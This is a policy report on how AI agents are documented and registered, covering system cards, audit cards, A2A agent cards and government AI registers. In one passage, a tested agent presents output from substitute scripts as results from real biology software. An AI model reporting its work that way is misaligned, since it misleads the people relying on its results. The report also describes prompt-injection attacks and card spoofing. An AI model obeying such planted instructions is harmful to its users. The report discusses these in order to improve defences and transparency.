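Some indicators would not apply to every agent. For example, an agent that works only inside a company's own database has no need to identify itself to websites. Giving its developer the point would repeat the problem with image labelling in the White House study, but withholding it would punish the developer for making a more limited product. It would be fairest to leave the indicator out of that agent's total. An agent that meets six of the nine indicators would score 67%, but if one of the other three did not apply, it would score six out of eight, or 75%.

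## What documents describe an agent?

Scoring agents would depend on developers publishing facts about the whole product, but most standard formats for documenting AI cover only part of it. Staufer and colleagues list twelve formats, from datasheets to safety cases, and say that nothing comparable to the Index's own entries exists for agents. The older formats are still useful for the parts they cover. A newer kind of document, in use since 2025, is a short file that describes how other software can connect to an agent.

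### Data, models and products

Timnit Gebru and colleagues set out a format for documenting datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). The creators of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses they recommend and who maintains it. Datasheets are for people deciding whether to train or test a model on the data. A datasheet can help explain a weakness in an agent's base model, such as poor Swahili, but it can't cover what the agent reads while it is in use, such as emails.

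Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card gives the model's version and intended uses, the data and measures its developer used to test it, results for different groups of people, and ethical considerations. It mainly serves developers who may build on the model. One of the original examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. That kind of program has no tools or permissions, so the format has no section for them.

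In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) find gaps in model cards even for ordinary language models. The original template doesn't require developers to link each claimed ability to a particular benchmark, prompt and measure, and it has no dedicated structure for safety tests. They also criticise FactSheets, a 2019 format in which suppliers describe an AI service, because a service may combine several models and depend on how a customer uses it. This focus on the whole service makes it harder to judge a single model but helps when judging an agent. FactSheets have fields for customer workflows, usage data retention and monitoring, which a buyer of HubSpot's Breeze would want to know about.

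System cards come closest to describing an agent, because they can cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. Their wider audience includes customers, researchers and regulators. But they have no fixed list of contents, so each developer decides what to include.

A document's title doesn't reliably indicate what it describes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a base model, although it includes agentic tests, while HubSpot's short "model card" describes Breeze, a finished product. A catalogue that recorded only whether a product had a "card" would treat the two as equivalent.

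### The ChatGPT Agent system card

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) is the clearest example of a document about a whole agent. The product combines a visual browser, a research tool, a terminal for running code, and connections to outside sources such as Google Drive. OpenAI considers three risks of this combination: prompt injections, mistakes by the agent, and harmful requests from users. The *Operator System Card* (2025), written six months earlier for the company's first browser agent, covers the same three risks.

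Prompt injection is more serious here than in earlier products because the agent can use several tools at once. An attacker could, for example, hide an instruction on a web page to copy a file from the user's Google Drive. OpenAI trained the model to ignore such instructions and added automated filters. It also limited what the terminal could download and turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not extract its contents. When the agent is logged in to something sensitive, such as a bank account, it pauses if the user looks away from the conversation.

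To prevent mistakes, OpenAI trained the agent to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. It also trained it to refuse some tasks altogether, including gambling and bank transfers. The main results, with those for the version of Operator that ran on OpenAI's o3 model, were:

| What the agent should do | ChatGPT Agent | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore planted instructions in a text browser | 99.5% | Not given |
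| Ignore planted instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Protect data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Protect data that it would have to fetch for the attacker | 67% | 75% |
| Ask for confirmation before relevant actions | 91% | 92.1% |
| Ask before a financial transaction | 100% | Not given |
| Refuse high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 98% |

The new agent did worse than the older one in four of the five comparisons, although two of the differences are very small. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these figures, but it doesn't give the number of cases behind them, so readers can't tell which differences are larger than chance would produce.

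The 67% is the most worrying result, since it means that a third of the attacks in that test succeeded. Although the system card describes an agent, its main prompt-injection figures come from tests of the model alone, which OpenAI warns left out the filters and other protections around it. The real product should do better, but customers can't tell by how much.

Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI does report measurements for some of the surrounding protections. It treated the agent as potentially able to help a novice cause severe biological harm, and built a two-stage monitor to catch dangerous answers. The first stage found 96% of the biology-related content. The second stage, which judges how dangerous that content is, caught 83.8% of the cases it should have in a deliberately difficult set. Comparable figures for the prompt-injection filters would have been useful.

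Some of the tests are too small to support much confidence. OpenAI tried eight tasks in which the agent might carelessly share sensitive data, and the agent passed all eight. But an agent that leaked data in one out of ten such tasks would pass all eight about 43% of the time.

An outside test shows why the version matters. Staff at SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, were testing the agent when it apparently changed. It stopped running long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after a single short step, usually of about 15 seconds. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the agent was worse at biology than o3, but SecureBio had probably not tested the intended product.

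In another SecureBio task, the agent could not install a piece of biology software. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real software, which a question-and-answer test would not have detected.

The card has important omissions. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a critique published the week after the launch, notes that OpenAI wrote nothing about misalignment, the risk that a system pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and didn't make clear whether it had put in place the security controls its own policy requires at this level of biological risk.

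The card also describes the product as it was at launch. OpenAI calls three of the protections (the pause in sensitive settings, the terminal limits and the disabled memory) measures "at launch" that it may reconsider. The product's entry in the AI Agent Index describes it five months later, but still records the disabled memory in the same terms. The entry's list of evaluated risks includes jailbreaks, bias and cyber misuse, but omits prompt injection and mistakes, the two risks most closely tied to the agent's tools, although the card reports results for both.

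### Have later documents caught up?

OpenAI has since published some of its evidence on agents outside system cards. For instance, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a company post about its browser agent, describes an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses so that OpenAI can fix them before anyone exploits them. A post suits information that changes often, but a buyer who looked only for a system card would miss it.

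Tests of newer models still leave much of the agent for the company that deploys it to check. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the 2026 model was better than before at resisting direct attacks, where the malicious instruction is in the user's own message. Results were less reassuring for indirect attacks, where the instruction is hidden in something the model reads. TechRepublic concludes that security still depends on the permissions and controls around the model, and advises companies to test connectors, uploads and browsing tools too.

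This division of labour may be unavoidable for a model that thousands of companies build on. But Anthropic makes Claude Code itself, so it could test that product's default settings. For a company that makes both a model and products, a card for the model and a shorter one for each product would work better than a single long document.

### What a reader needs to know about a test

A test result such as 95% means little unless the reader knows who ran the test and on what. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report this context. An audit card can be a separate document or a section of a system card. In it, testers describe six features of the test, justify their choices, and state their assumptions and limitations. Leon Staufer also led the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index.

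The researchers also scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on a feature, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The table shows the average scores, along with answers to the same six questions for the outside prompt-injection testing described in the ChatGPT Agent card.

| Feature | What the reader needs to know | Average in 20 reports | ChatGPT Agent: outside prompt-injection tests |
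|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 | Several cybersecurity organisations, not named |
| What | The system and the risk tested, and when the result expires | 1.25 | Prompt injection, especially to steal data |
| How | The procedure and the meaning of the scores | 1.15 | Attack details withheld for security |
| Access | What the testers could see, and their time and resources | 0.35 | Not stated |
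| Integrity | Who chose the testers and who paid them | 0.15 | Not stated |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to correct it | 1.10 | Not stated |

Only three of the 20 reports contained any information on how testers were chosen and paid, and none fully described the testers' access. Readers need these details to judge how demanding a test was, because a company could give testers only two days, hide the agent's logs, and still truthfully report that they found nothing serious.

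The scores measure how complete a report is, not how good the test was. A developer that said it had no outside review, and explained why, would get full marks for that feature. Reporting also varied within a single company, with average scores for Google DeepMind's four documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

In the ChatGPT Agent card, OpenAI describes SecureBio's biology tests much better than the prompt-injection tests. It names the organisation and states that eight SecureBio staff took part, using a version of the agent trained not to refuse requests. Two virologists spent about ten hours looking for dangerous behaviour. Readers can argue about whether that was enough time, which they can't do for the prompt-injection tests.

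*Audit Cards* makes the especially useful suggestion that testers state what would make their result obsolete, such as substantial further training, a changed component or use in a new setting. A report on a refund agent might become obsolete as soon as the agent could refund larger sums, even if its model stayed the same.

Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on how researchers and companies report AI tests, and grouped the problems into three categories: reproducibility (whether others can repeat the test), accessibility (whether readers can find and understand the results) and accountability (whether anyone can challenge them). Their EvalCard is a summary table that lists each result with its benchmark, measure and prompting method, and has a separate part for outside risk assessments.

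They tried to fill in a card for each of three models from public documents:

- For OLMo 2, an open model, the results were scattered across a paper's tables and appendix. The only safety figure was an average of 80.6 over six datasets.
- For Qwen3-4B-Base, they found no specific safety tests. The release announcement mentioned training in 119 languages, without making clear which of them the developer had tested.
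- For Gemini Flash 2.0, Google mentioned a review by its internal safety committee but gave no concrete findings.

A single average, such as OLMo's 80.6, can hide a serious weakness. If it is a simple mean of the six datasets, a model could reach it by scoring 96 on five of them and under 4 on the sixth. The average would then badly mislead a customer who cared mainly about the sixth dataset's subject.

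EvalCards would need additions to describe agents. The preliminary version has rows for languages and benchmarks but none for tools, permissions or the software around the model. A company could add these without much difficulty, and the rule that every score must appear with its conditions would work equally well for agents. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether readers understand the cards better than ordinary reports.

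### Cards that agents read

Software can now read descriptions of agents too. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could give each other work. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project, says the protocol's first stable version came out in March 2026. An agent that uses A2A publishes a small structured file describing itself, called an Agent Card. The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index also called its entries agent cards, but researchers wrote those for people to read.

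The file sits at a fixed path, /.well-known/agent-card.json, on the operator's web domain. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, which are the agent's name, description, version, connection details, technical capabilities, input and output formats, and skills. The operator may add its own name, a link to documentation, login methods and a signature. A card for an imaginary shoe shop's agent might look like this in simplified notation:

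```
name:                 Returns Assistant
description:          Arranges returns and refunds for Example Shoes
version:              2.3.0
provider:             Example Shoes Ltd
supportedInterfaces:  the shop's server, JSON-RPC, protocol 1.0
capabilities:         streaming: yes; push notifications: no
defaultInputModes:    text
defaultOutputModes:   text
skills:
    id:               refund
    name:             Refund an order
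    description:      Refunds unworn shoes. Staff approve refunds above £50.
    tags:             returns, refunds
signatures:           made with the key "shop-key-1"
```

Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to return a pair of boots. The exchange, as Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes the protocol, would go roughly like this:

1. The shopping agent requests the card from the fixed path on the shop's domain.
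2. It goes through the connection details in order and picks the first type it can use.
3. It compares the skills with the customer's request and decides whether the shop's agent is suitable.
4. It sends a message, and the shop's agent may open a task with its own number.
5. The task moves through stages such as "working", "input required" and "completed", and the shopping agent follows its progress.

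The protocol leaves the third step to whoever builds the shopping agent, which may just have a language model read the descriptions. There is also no standard registry of agents to search. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, notes that an agent can look for others before or during a task. If it looks during a task, the customer may never see the card, so a warning in a separate PDF would probably not affect the choice of agent.

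None of the standard fields listed contains safety evidence. The login methods protect the connection, and the documentation link could lead to a system card, but the operator doesn't have to provide one. Storyteq, a marketing software company that publishes agent cards, tells developers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or the choice of model. These omissions follow from the protocol's purpose. Ghumare explains that it treats the other agent as opaque so that companies can work together without revealing their models, tools or memory. Those hidden parts determine what damage a mistake can do.

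Under the protocol, if the shop's agent reaches a step that needs a person's permission, it can mark the task "authorisation required" and explain why. The shopping agent then knows that approval is needed now. But the card has no place to record whether the shop's agent always stops for refunds above £50, except in free text that nobody has checked.

### What does a signature prove?

A signed card lets readers detect tampering. To sign it, the operator puts the contents into a standard order and spacing, so that the same card always produces the same text. The operator then signs that text with a private key and tells readers where to find the matching public key. If someone later changes £50 to £500 on the card, the signature check fails.

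Tampering with a card could do damage. Ghumare cites work by the security company Palo Alto Networks on "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker's server. An attacker can also hide a prompt injection in a skill's description, which the other agent's model will read. *Card signing*, a guide for the AG2 software framework for building agents, therefore describes checking cards that come from a registry or a stored copy, as well as those fetched directly.

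But signatures are optional, and a valid one doesn't show that the card is true. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* advertises signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare explains more carefully that a signature protects the card's contents, but the reader must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A fraudster can create a key, sign a false card and pass the check. If the reader already knows that a key belongs to Example Shoes, the signature shows that Example Shoes made the statement.

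The signature still doesn't show that the statement is true. The shop could switch off staff approval and leave the £50 sentence in place, and the signature would remain valid. Technical claims are easier to check in use. If a card lists streaming and the agent can't stream, the failure will show up the first time a client tries it. The missing approval would probably go unnoticed at least until the agent paid out a large refund.

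The official registry for the Model Context Protocol, which opened in preview in September 2025, lists servers that supply tools to agents. An entry gives the server's name, description and version, and where to download or connect to it. Publishers must show that they control the GitHub account or web domain that appears in the server's name. This makes impersonation harder, but it doesn't establish that the tools are safe.

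The protocol has a few labels that relate more directly to safety. A tool's maker can mark it as read-only or potentially destructive, and an agent's software can use the label to decide when to ask the user. Under the specification, the software must not trust these labels unless they come from a trusted server. Otherwise, the maker of a malicious tool could get around this check by labeling it read-only.

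Some agents, such as ChatGPT Agent, identify themselves to websites by signing their requests under RFC 9421, a technical standard from 2024. The sender chooses parts of the request, such as the site's address and the time, and signs them. It then adds one line that lists those parts and names the key, and another that contains the signature. The site looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature doesn't show whether the agent is acting on its user's wishes or on an instruction it read on a previous page.

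### A record that connects the documents

Machine-readable cards can stay current, but they lack the evidence found in system cards, which soon go out of date. A useful record would link the two by version number. The closest proposal from 2026 is *Evaluation Cards*, a separate project from EvalCards. It combines a reporting format with data from individual test runs and information about the benchmarks, and presents them differently to different readers. The project also continuously monitors the state of public reporting.

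That proposal is mainly about test results, so a record for agents would need to add permissions, component versions and incidents. It could contain the following:

| Part of the record | Contents | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Name, developer, deployer and a link to the machine-readable card | Deployer |
| Versions | The current base model, standing instructions, tools and scaffolding, with the date each last changed | Developer, with the deployer's own changes |
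| Permissions | What the agent can read and change, and which actions need approval | Deployer |
| Tests | A link to each report, the versions tested, the six audit-card features and the changes that would make the result obsolete | Tester |
| Incidents | A link to each report, the versions affected and any fix | Incident database, with the developer's reply |
| Corrections | Where to challenge a statement and how soon to expect an answer | Developer |

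Testers should sign their own reports. If the shoe shop hired a security company, that company's signature on the full report would let readers confirm that the shop hadn't changed a failure into a pass. A summary signed by the shop would show only what the shop claimed about the test. Incident entries should also come from outsiders, since a developer has a reason to leave them out.

Suppose the tester checked version 2.3.0 of the Returns Assistant with refunds limited to £200, and said that a higher limit would make the result out of date. The shop then releases version 2.4.0 with a limit of £1,000. Software could compare the two entries and mark the test as out of date. A shopping agent whose owner requires a current test could then refuse to use the new version, or ask the owner first. Correcting a spelling mistake in the Returns Assistant's greeting would not make the test out of date.

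This would require testers to decide which changes make a test obsolete. If every update did, products that change several times a week would rarely have a valid test, but if the conditions were too loose, a developer could replace the base model and keep advertising the old result. A change of model, tools or permissions should normally count. Customers of a product like Breeze would also depend on the model's supplier to announce changes to the model.

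Developers may object to the work, and smaller ones have a fair point. But they don't need to run new tests to fill in the record. They can state that no test exists, which takes little effort and gives buyers definite information. *Evaluation Cards* is similarly permissive and offers a reporting standard rather than a prescriptive checklist. For agents, at least the version numbers should be compulsory, because without them nobody can match a test to the product on sale.

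A2A could link to such a record without a new protocol, since its cards already allow extensions. An operator could put the link in an extension and sign the card, so that no one could secretly redirect readers to a different record. The record's main entries should be fixed values, such as dates, version numbers and "yes", "no" or "not tested", instead of free text. Software can compare fixed values reliably, and they leave an attacker much less room to hide an instruction to the agent that reads them.

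## What have public registers of AI systems achieved?

Several governments keep official registers of AI systems. Their main achievement so far has been to let outsiders find problems in how public bodies use AI. But the registers have large gaps, even where the law requires an entry, and their forms have little room for the most important facts about an agent.

| Register | Who must register | What one entry describes | When | Who checks | Who can read it |
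|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI inventory | Federal agencies, except the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | One use of AI | Every year | The White House budget office, with occasional outside audits | Anyone, apart from withheld entries |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some of their public bodies | One tool that affects the public | No fixed yearly date | The government itself | Anyone |
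| Dutch Algorithm Register | Public bodies, with ministries working to targets agreed with parliament | One algorithm, which may be a simple set of rules | At any time | The body that uses it | Anyone |
| Chinese algorithm and AI filings | Providers of services that could influence public opinion | One algorithm, AI service or application | Around launch | The national internet regulator and its local offices | The regulator, with a shorter public list |
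| EU database of high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems, and public authorities that use them | One high-risk system, or one that its supplier considers exempt | Before sale or use | National regulators | Anyone, apart from a closed section |

### The US federal inventory

The inventory began with an executive order in 2020, and Congress later required it by law. Under the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025), agencies list every use of AI from early development to retirement, whether they built the system or bought it. If they are unsure whether a use counts, they should include it.

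Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses, up 105% in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives about the same total but an increase of only 69%. The increases differ because the first account uses a 2024 total of 1,757, while the second, judging by its percentages, uses about 2,130. The lower figure may be an early count without late submissions. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), so about half the entries describe plans or retired systems.

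The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked an early round of inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 20 of 23 large civilian agencies reported about 1,200 uses, but only five gave complete information for each one. The other 15 agencies' inventories had gaps or errors. Some didn't state whether a system was in use yet, and two agencies had listed systems they later decided were not AI. GAO told all 15 to correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security submitted its next inventory in response, but GAO found that it still had gaps.

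Unreported systems are much harder for auditors to find than empty fields in a register. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently reported its AI uses. The agency published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026), officials believed from 2021 to 2023 that they had nothing to report. But GAO mentions that the agency once ran GovCon Match, a public tool that used machine learning to match small businesses with government buyers, so the officials were wrong if it was running in those years.

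The newest inventory still lacks much of the most important information. Agencies must answer extra questions about "high-impact" uses, where AI is the main basis for a decision with serious consequences. Brookings found 445 such uses in 2025. More than 85% of those already in operation lacked some of the required risk information, counting answers such as "in process" as missing.

Even so, the inventory has helped outsiders spot inconsistencies in how agencies classify their systems. For example, Brookings noticed that two offices in the Department of Justice had listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one had called it high-impact. The classification matters to prisoners because the tool has played a part in decisions about early release. Without the two entries, people outside the department would probably not have learned of the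 contradiction.

The inventories also show broad changes in AI use, though changes in reporting may account for some of them. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies roughly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while those involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Better reporting alone is unlikely to explain why generative AI uses grew so much faster than the rest.

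### The UK and Dutch registers

British departments publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The records cover the data, the underlying technology and risk management, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*. If officials use a tool to make quicker decisions, its record also describes the role of trained staff.

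The UK government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for all relevant tools that departments had identified by that March. It kept that promise, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, which reported a total of 125 records in April 2026. The achievement is limited because the promise excluded the public bodies attached to departments, and a department could meet it without finding any tools it had previously overlooked. To estimate how many records are missing, researchers would need to compare the register with another source, such as government contracts.

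The Dutch government's *Algorithm Register* is more than ten times larger than the British one. It had 675 entries at the start of 2025, according to a ministerial letter to the lower house of parliament, and 1,424 in early May 2026. The Dutch register accepts entries from municipalities and covers simple rule-based systems, so its size doesn't prove that Dutch public bodies are more open than British ones.

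Political pressure probably contributed to the growth. Members of parliament had complained about slow progress and passed several motions, and ministries responded by promising to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. One ministry told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that it would add all its "impactful" algorithms, the next category down, by the end of 2026.

The entries are spread unevenly across ministries. In August 2025 the economics ministry, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2025), counted 19 entries from its organisations. The Ministerie van Defensie had two, a dashboard on military readiness and a program that blacks out text in documents, both in the lowest category. These two entries are unlikely to represent how the Dutch armed forces use algorithms.

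The register's primary purpose is transparency towards citizens, but other public bodies, regulators and researchers increasingly use it, according to the same ministerial letter that gave the figure of 675. Citizens may still benefit indirectly if a regulator spots a problem.

### China's filings

China's system covers companies, not government departments, and focuses on influence over the public rather than safety in general. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of the country's AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026), providers of recommendation algorithms must file them and carry out a security assessment if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Filing duties also apply to services that generate synthetic text, images or sound, and to companies that only supply the technology.

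China has a separate procedure for generative AI services. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing and local offices had registered 435 applications that run on an already filed model, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports another 48 services and 46 applications for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert reports a further 72 services and 49 applications for March and April. The totals through April are therefore 868 services and 530 applications.

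An agent catalogue could borrow the separation of services from applications. This resembles the distinction between a base model and a product built on it, so a company like HubSpot would have its own entry instead of relying on its model supplier's. But the filing totals don't show how many providers avoided filing, and a security assessment that only the regulator sees is of little use to a buyer.

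### The EU database after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act will go further than any of these, because it will require companies to register high-risk systems in a public database. Article 49 requires suppliers to register these systems before selling them, and public authorities to register their use of them. Most of these systems are classed as high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring staff or deciding on benefits. Article 71 makes the database public, except for a section on policing, migration and border control. Systems used in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

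The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on 24 July, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The database therefore has no total worth comparing with the others yet, and it won't show how well compulsory registration works until 2028 at the earliest.

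The Omnibus also nearly removed one of the database's most useful parts, the entries for systems that suppliers have decided are not high-risk even though their purpose is on the list. A supplier can decide this if, for example, the system only does a minor preparatory task. In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending the duty to register these systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*. Parliament and the member states put the duty back, though with simpler entries, as *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Suppliers must also write down their reasons for deciding that a system is not high-risk before they sell it.

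American experience suggests that Parliament and the member states were right. The 2025 federal inventory lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Because agencies had to report these exemptions, Brookings could see that two agencies in the same department followed different rules. The immigration enforcement agency removed the high-impact label when AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while the border agency kept it for uses where AI was not the only basis.

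### New York's register of developers

New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to register themselves rather than their products. They must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating such a model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and authorizes a new office in the department to make detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

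The statement gives the company's name, its main address and its offices in the state. A private company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The threshold is 50% for a publicly traded company. The version published by the New York State Senate also requires three named contacts to answer the authorities' questions, and developers share the cost of running the system. The law also covers those who operate without a current filing or submit false information.

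This would help an official reach a developer quickly after an incident, but it wouldn't show which agents the developer sells or what they can do. HubSpot would probably not have to file anything, since it doesn't develop such a model.

### Why do entries go missing?

Unclear definitions lead registers to both overcount and undercount uses of AI. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that neither the agency's AI strategy nor its actual use had changed much. The agency had begun to include research and development projects. Without NASA, the number of reported federal uses rose by about 51% instead of 69%. Brookings also found that some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as uses of AI, sometimes more than once, while others left them out.

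A narrower definition of high risk can also leave a use in the inventory but exempt it from questions about its risks. The Biden administration required information about risks when AI controlled or "significantly influenced" certain decisions. The Trump administration changed this to uses where AI is the principal basis for the decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 lost their high-risk status and eight gained it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the main basis.

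This could matter a great deal for agents. Suppose an agent collects the evidence on a benefit claim and drafts a refusal, which an official approves. The agency could argue that the official's judgement was the principal basis for the refusal, even if the official spent ten seconds on it and never saw the evidence that the agent left out.

The public US inventory exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic research. According to Brookings, it also leaves out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, deployed in other agencies.

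Public bodies often face no penalty for leaving a system out. The British guidance uses the word "must" but names no consequence for failing to publish, according to *Dispatch #29*, a critical newsletter by morganhalewriter. After the Small Business Administration went four years without an inventory, GAO recommended that it adopt policies to make sure it complies.

Registers change agencies' behaviour when entries carry consequences, though not always in the intended way. American agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum safety practices for high-impact uses of AI or stop those uses. FedScoop reports that several agencies altered their inventories around that time, adding detail in some cases and removing the high-impact label in others. Some of the removals may have been justified, but agencies have an obvious incentive to reclassify their own systems if doing so exempts them from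 a rule.

The most sympathetic explanation is a shortage of staff. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), staff at a Dutch public body have to start with all its algorithms and AI systems, choose which ones belong in the register, sort them into categories, and write and check the descriptions. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, says that smaller organisations more often lag behind on transparency because they have limited capacity to manage new technology as well as use it.

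### What would an agent's entry contain?

A Dutch register entry, last updated on 16 April 2026, describes NiZo, which handles the forms that new healthcare providers send to the Dutch health inspectorate when they register. An algorithm in NiZo helps decide which providers should have priority, and this prompts the inspectorate to request something further. NiZo isn't an agent, because it follows a fixed decision tree and doesn't choose its own tools, but like many enterprise agents it starts work when a form arrives rather than when someone types a question.

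The entry works well for NiZo. It explains what triggers the algorithm, what kind of logic it uses and what happens next. It also lists NiZo as in use and "impactful", and records that it has had a data protection impact assessment. Readers have less need to know about the algorithm's permissions because it only sets priorities.

Suppose the inspectorate replaced the decision tree with an agent that could look up a provider's history, email it with questions and change its record. Readers would then need to know much more. The US form has up to 32 questions, and it shows how far a fairly detailed government form would get:

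| What a reader needs to know | Closest question on the US form | What the form has no place for |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Who supplied the system? | The model and its version |
| Tools | What are the system's outputs? | Which tools the agent can use |
| Permissions | Does it involve personal information? Does it have security approval? | Which records it can read, change or delete |
| Autonomy | Is the use high-impact? | Which steps need a person's approval |
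| Stopping | Is there an appropriate fail-safe? | What the fail-safe does, and who can use it |
| Testing | Did testing take place before deployment? | The results, and the version tested |

An agency could mention the tools under "outputs", a free-text field, but it doesn't have to. The questions about the fail-safe and testing are multiple choice and apply only to high-impact uses in full operation. An agency would not have to answer them for an agent in a pilot, even if the agent was already emailing real healthcare providers.

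The form also includes questions missing from the AI Agent Index, such as whether people can appeal against an outcome and whether staff have had training. The answers depend on who uses an agent and for what, so a developer's documents could not provide them for the Index. A register could link to a catalogue entry for the product and record only the agency's own settings and safeguards.

Many AI agents used by government might never get an individual entry, because OMB's guidance lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software together unless a use is high-impact. These uses include sorting incoming email, generating code, and finding and booking travel accommodation. The rule saves agencies a lot of paperwork and makes sense for a tool that only drafts text, but less so for an agent with access to an employee's whole inbox, because the list doesn't distinguish between software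 that suggests an action and software that carries it out.

### Should registration be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory registration is that it covers systems that researchers would not choose or could not find. The AI Agent Index covers only prominent products, and most of their developers didn't reply to its researchers. When registration is a legal duty, a regulator can act on an empty field. A form that stays the same from year to year also makes comparison easier. Brookings had to match uses across two years by agency and name, because several agencies left out the identification numbers that would have made matching reliable.

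Registration takes work, but the amount is manageable. In 2025, 11 small American agencies reported 60 uses, an average of between five and six each. Large organisations have more entries to write, and finding all their systems may take longer than filling in the forms. But they arguably need an internal list anyway, because they can't switch off an agent in an emergency if they don't know they are running it.

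Stale entries are a more serious objection for agents, which can change several times a month. The combined US inventory for 2025 did not come out until April 2026. A yearly deadline is adequate for facts such as an agent's purpose, but a change of base model or permissions should trigger an update within days. Showing the age of information, as the Dutch register does, also helps readers cope with old entries. Australian federal agencies must publish statements about their use of AI, and ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* automatically checks them every day. It has recorded 436 changes since November 2025, though some may be trivial.

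Security justifies hiding some details, but rarely the existence of a whole system. OMB lets agencies withhold information for legal reasons, but they must publish the rest of the entry and may not withhold anything merely to avoid embarrassment. If an agency waives a safety requirement for a secret use, it must still publish how many such uses there are and how many requirements it waived for each. The EU's closed section, which regulators can read but the public can't, is another reasonable compromise. Both approaches are better than the complete exemption for the US Defense Department, under which outsiders don't even learn how many uses there are.

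The most convincing objection is that publishing a statement can become a box-ticking exercise. The Australian tracker also measures how much wording agencies share, and it rates one department's statement as 0% original. Other agencies may have copied that department's text, but standard wording tells readers little about a particular agency. ADM+S's *AI Transparency in Practice*, a University of Sydney-led study of the same statements, found that many were hard to find and that the level of detail varied greatly. It found no statement for 30 bodies that might have needed one, although the responsible agency considered them exempt. Apple's privacy labels had a similar weakness, as they were compulsory but many were wrong.

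Compulsory registration is easiest to defend for agents that public bodies use to make or prepare decisions about people. Someone who applies for a benefit can't apply elsewhere, and may not know that an agent was involved. For commercial agents, a short entry would be a sensible start. It could name the developer, the base model and a contact, and state what the agent can change, which actions need approval and how to stop it. Most developers should already have these facts, so an entry would take little work.

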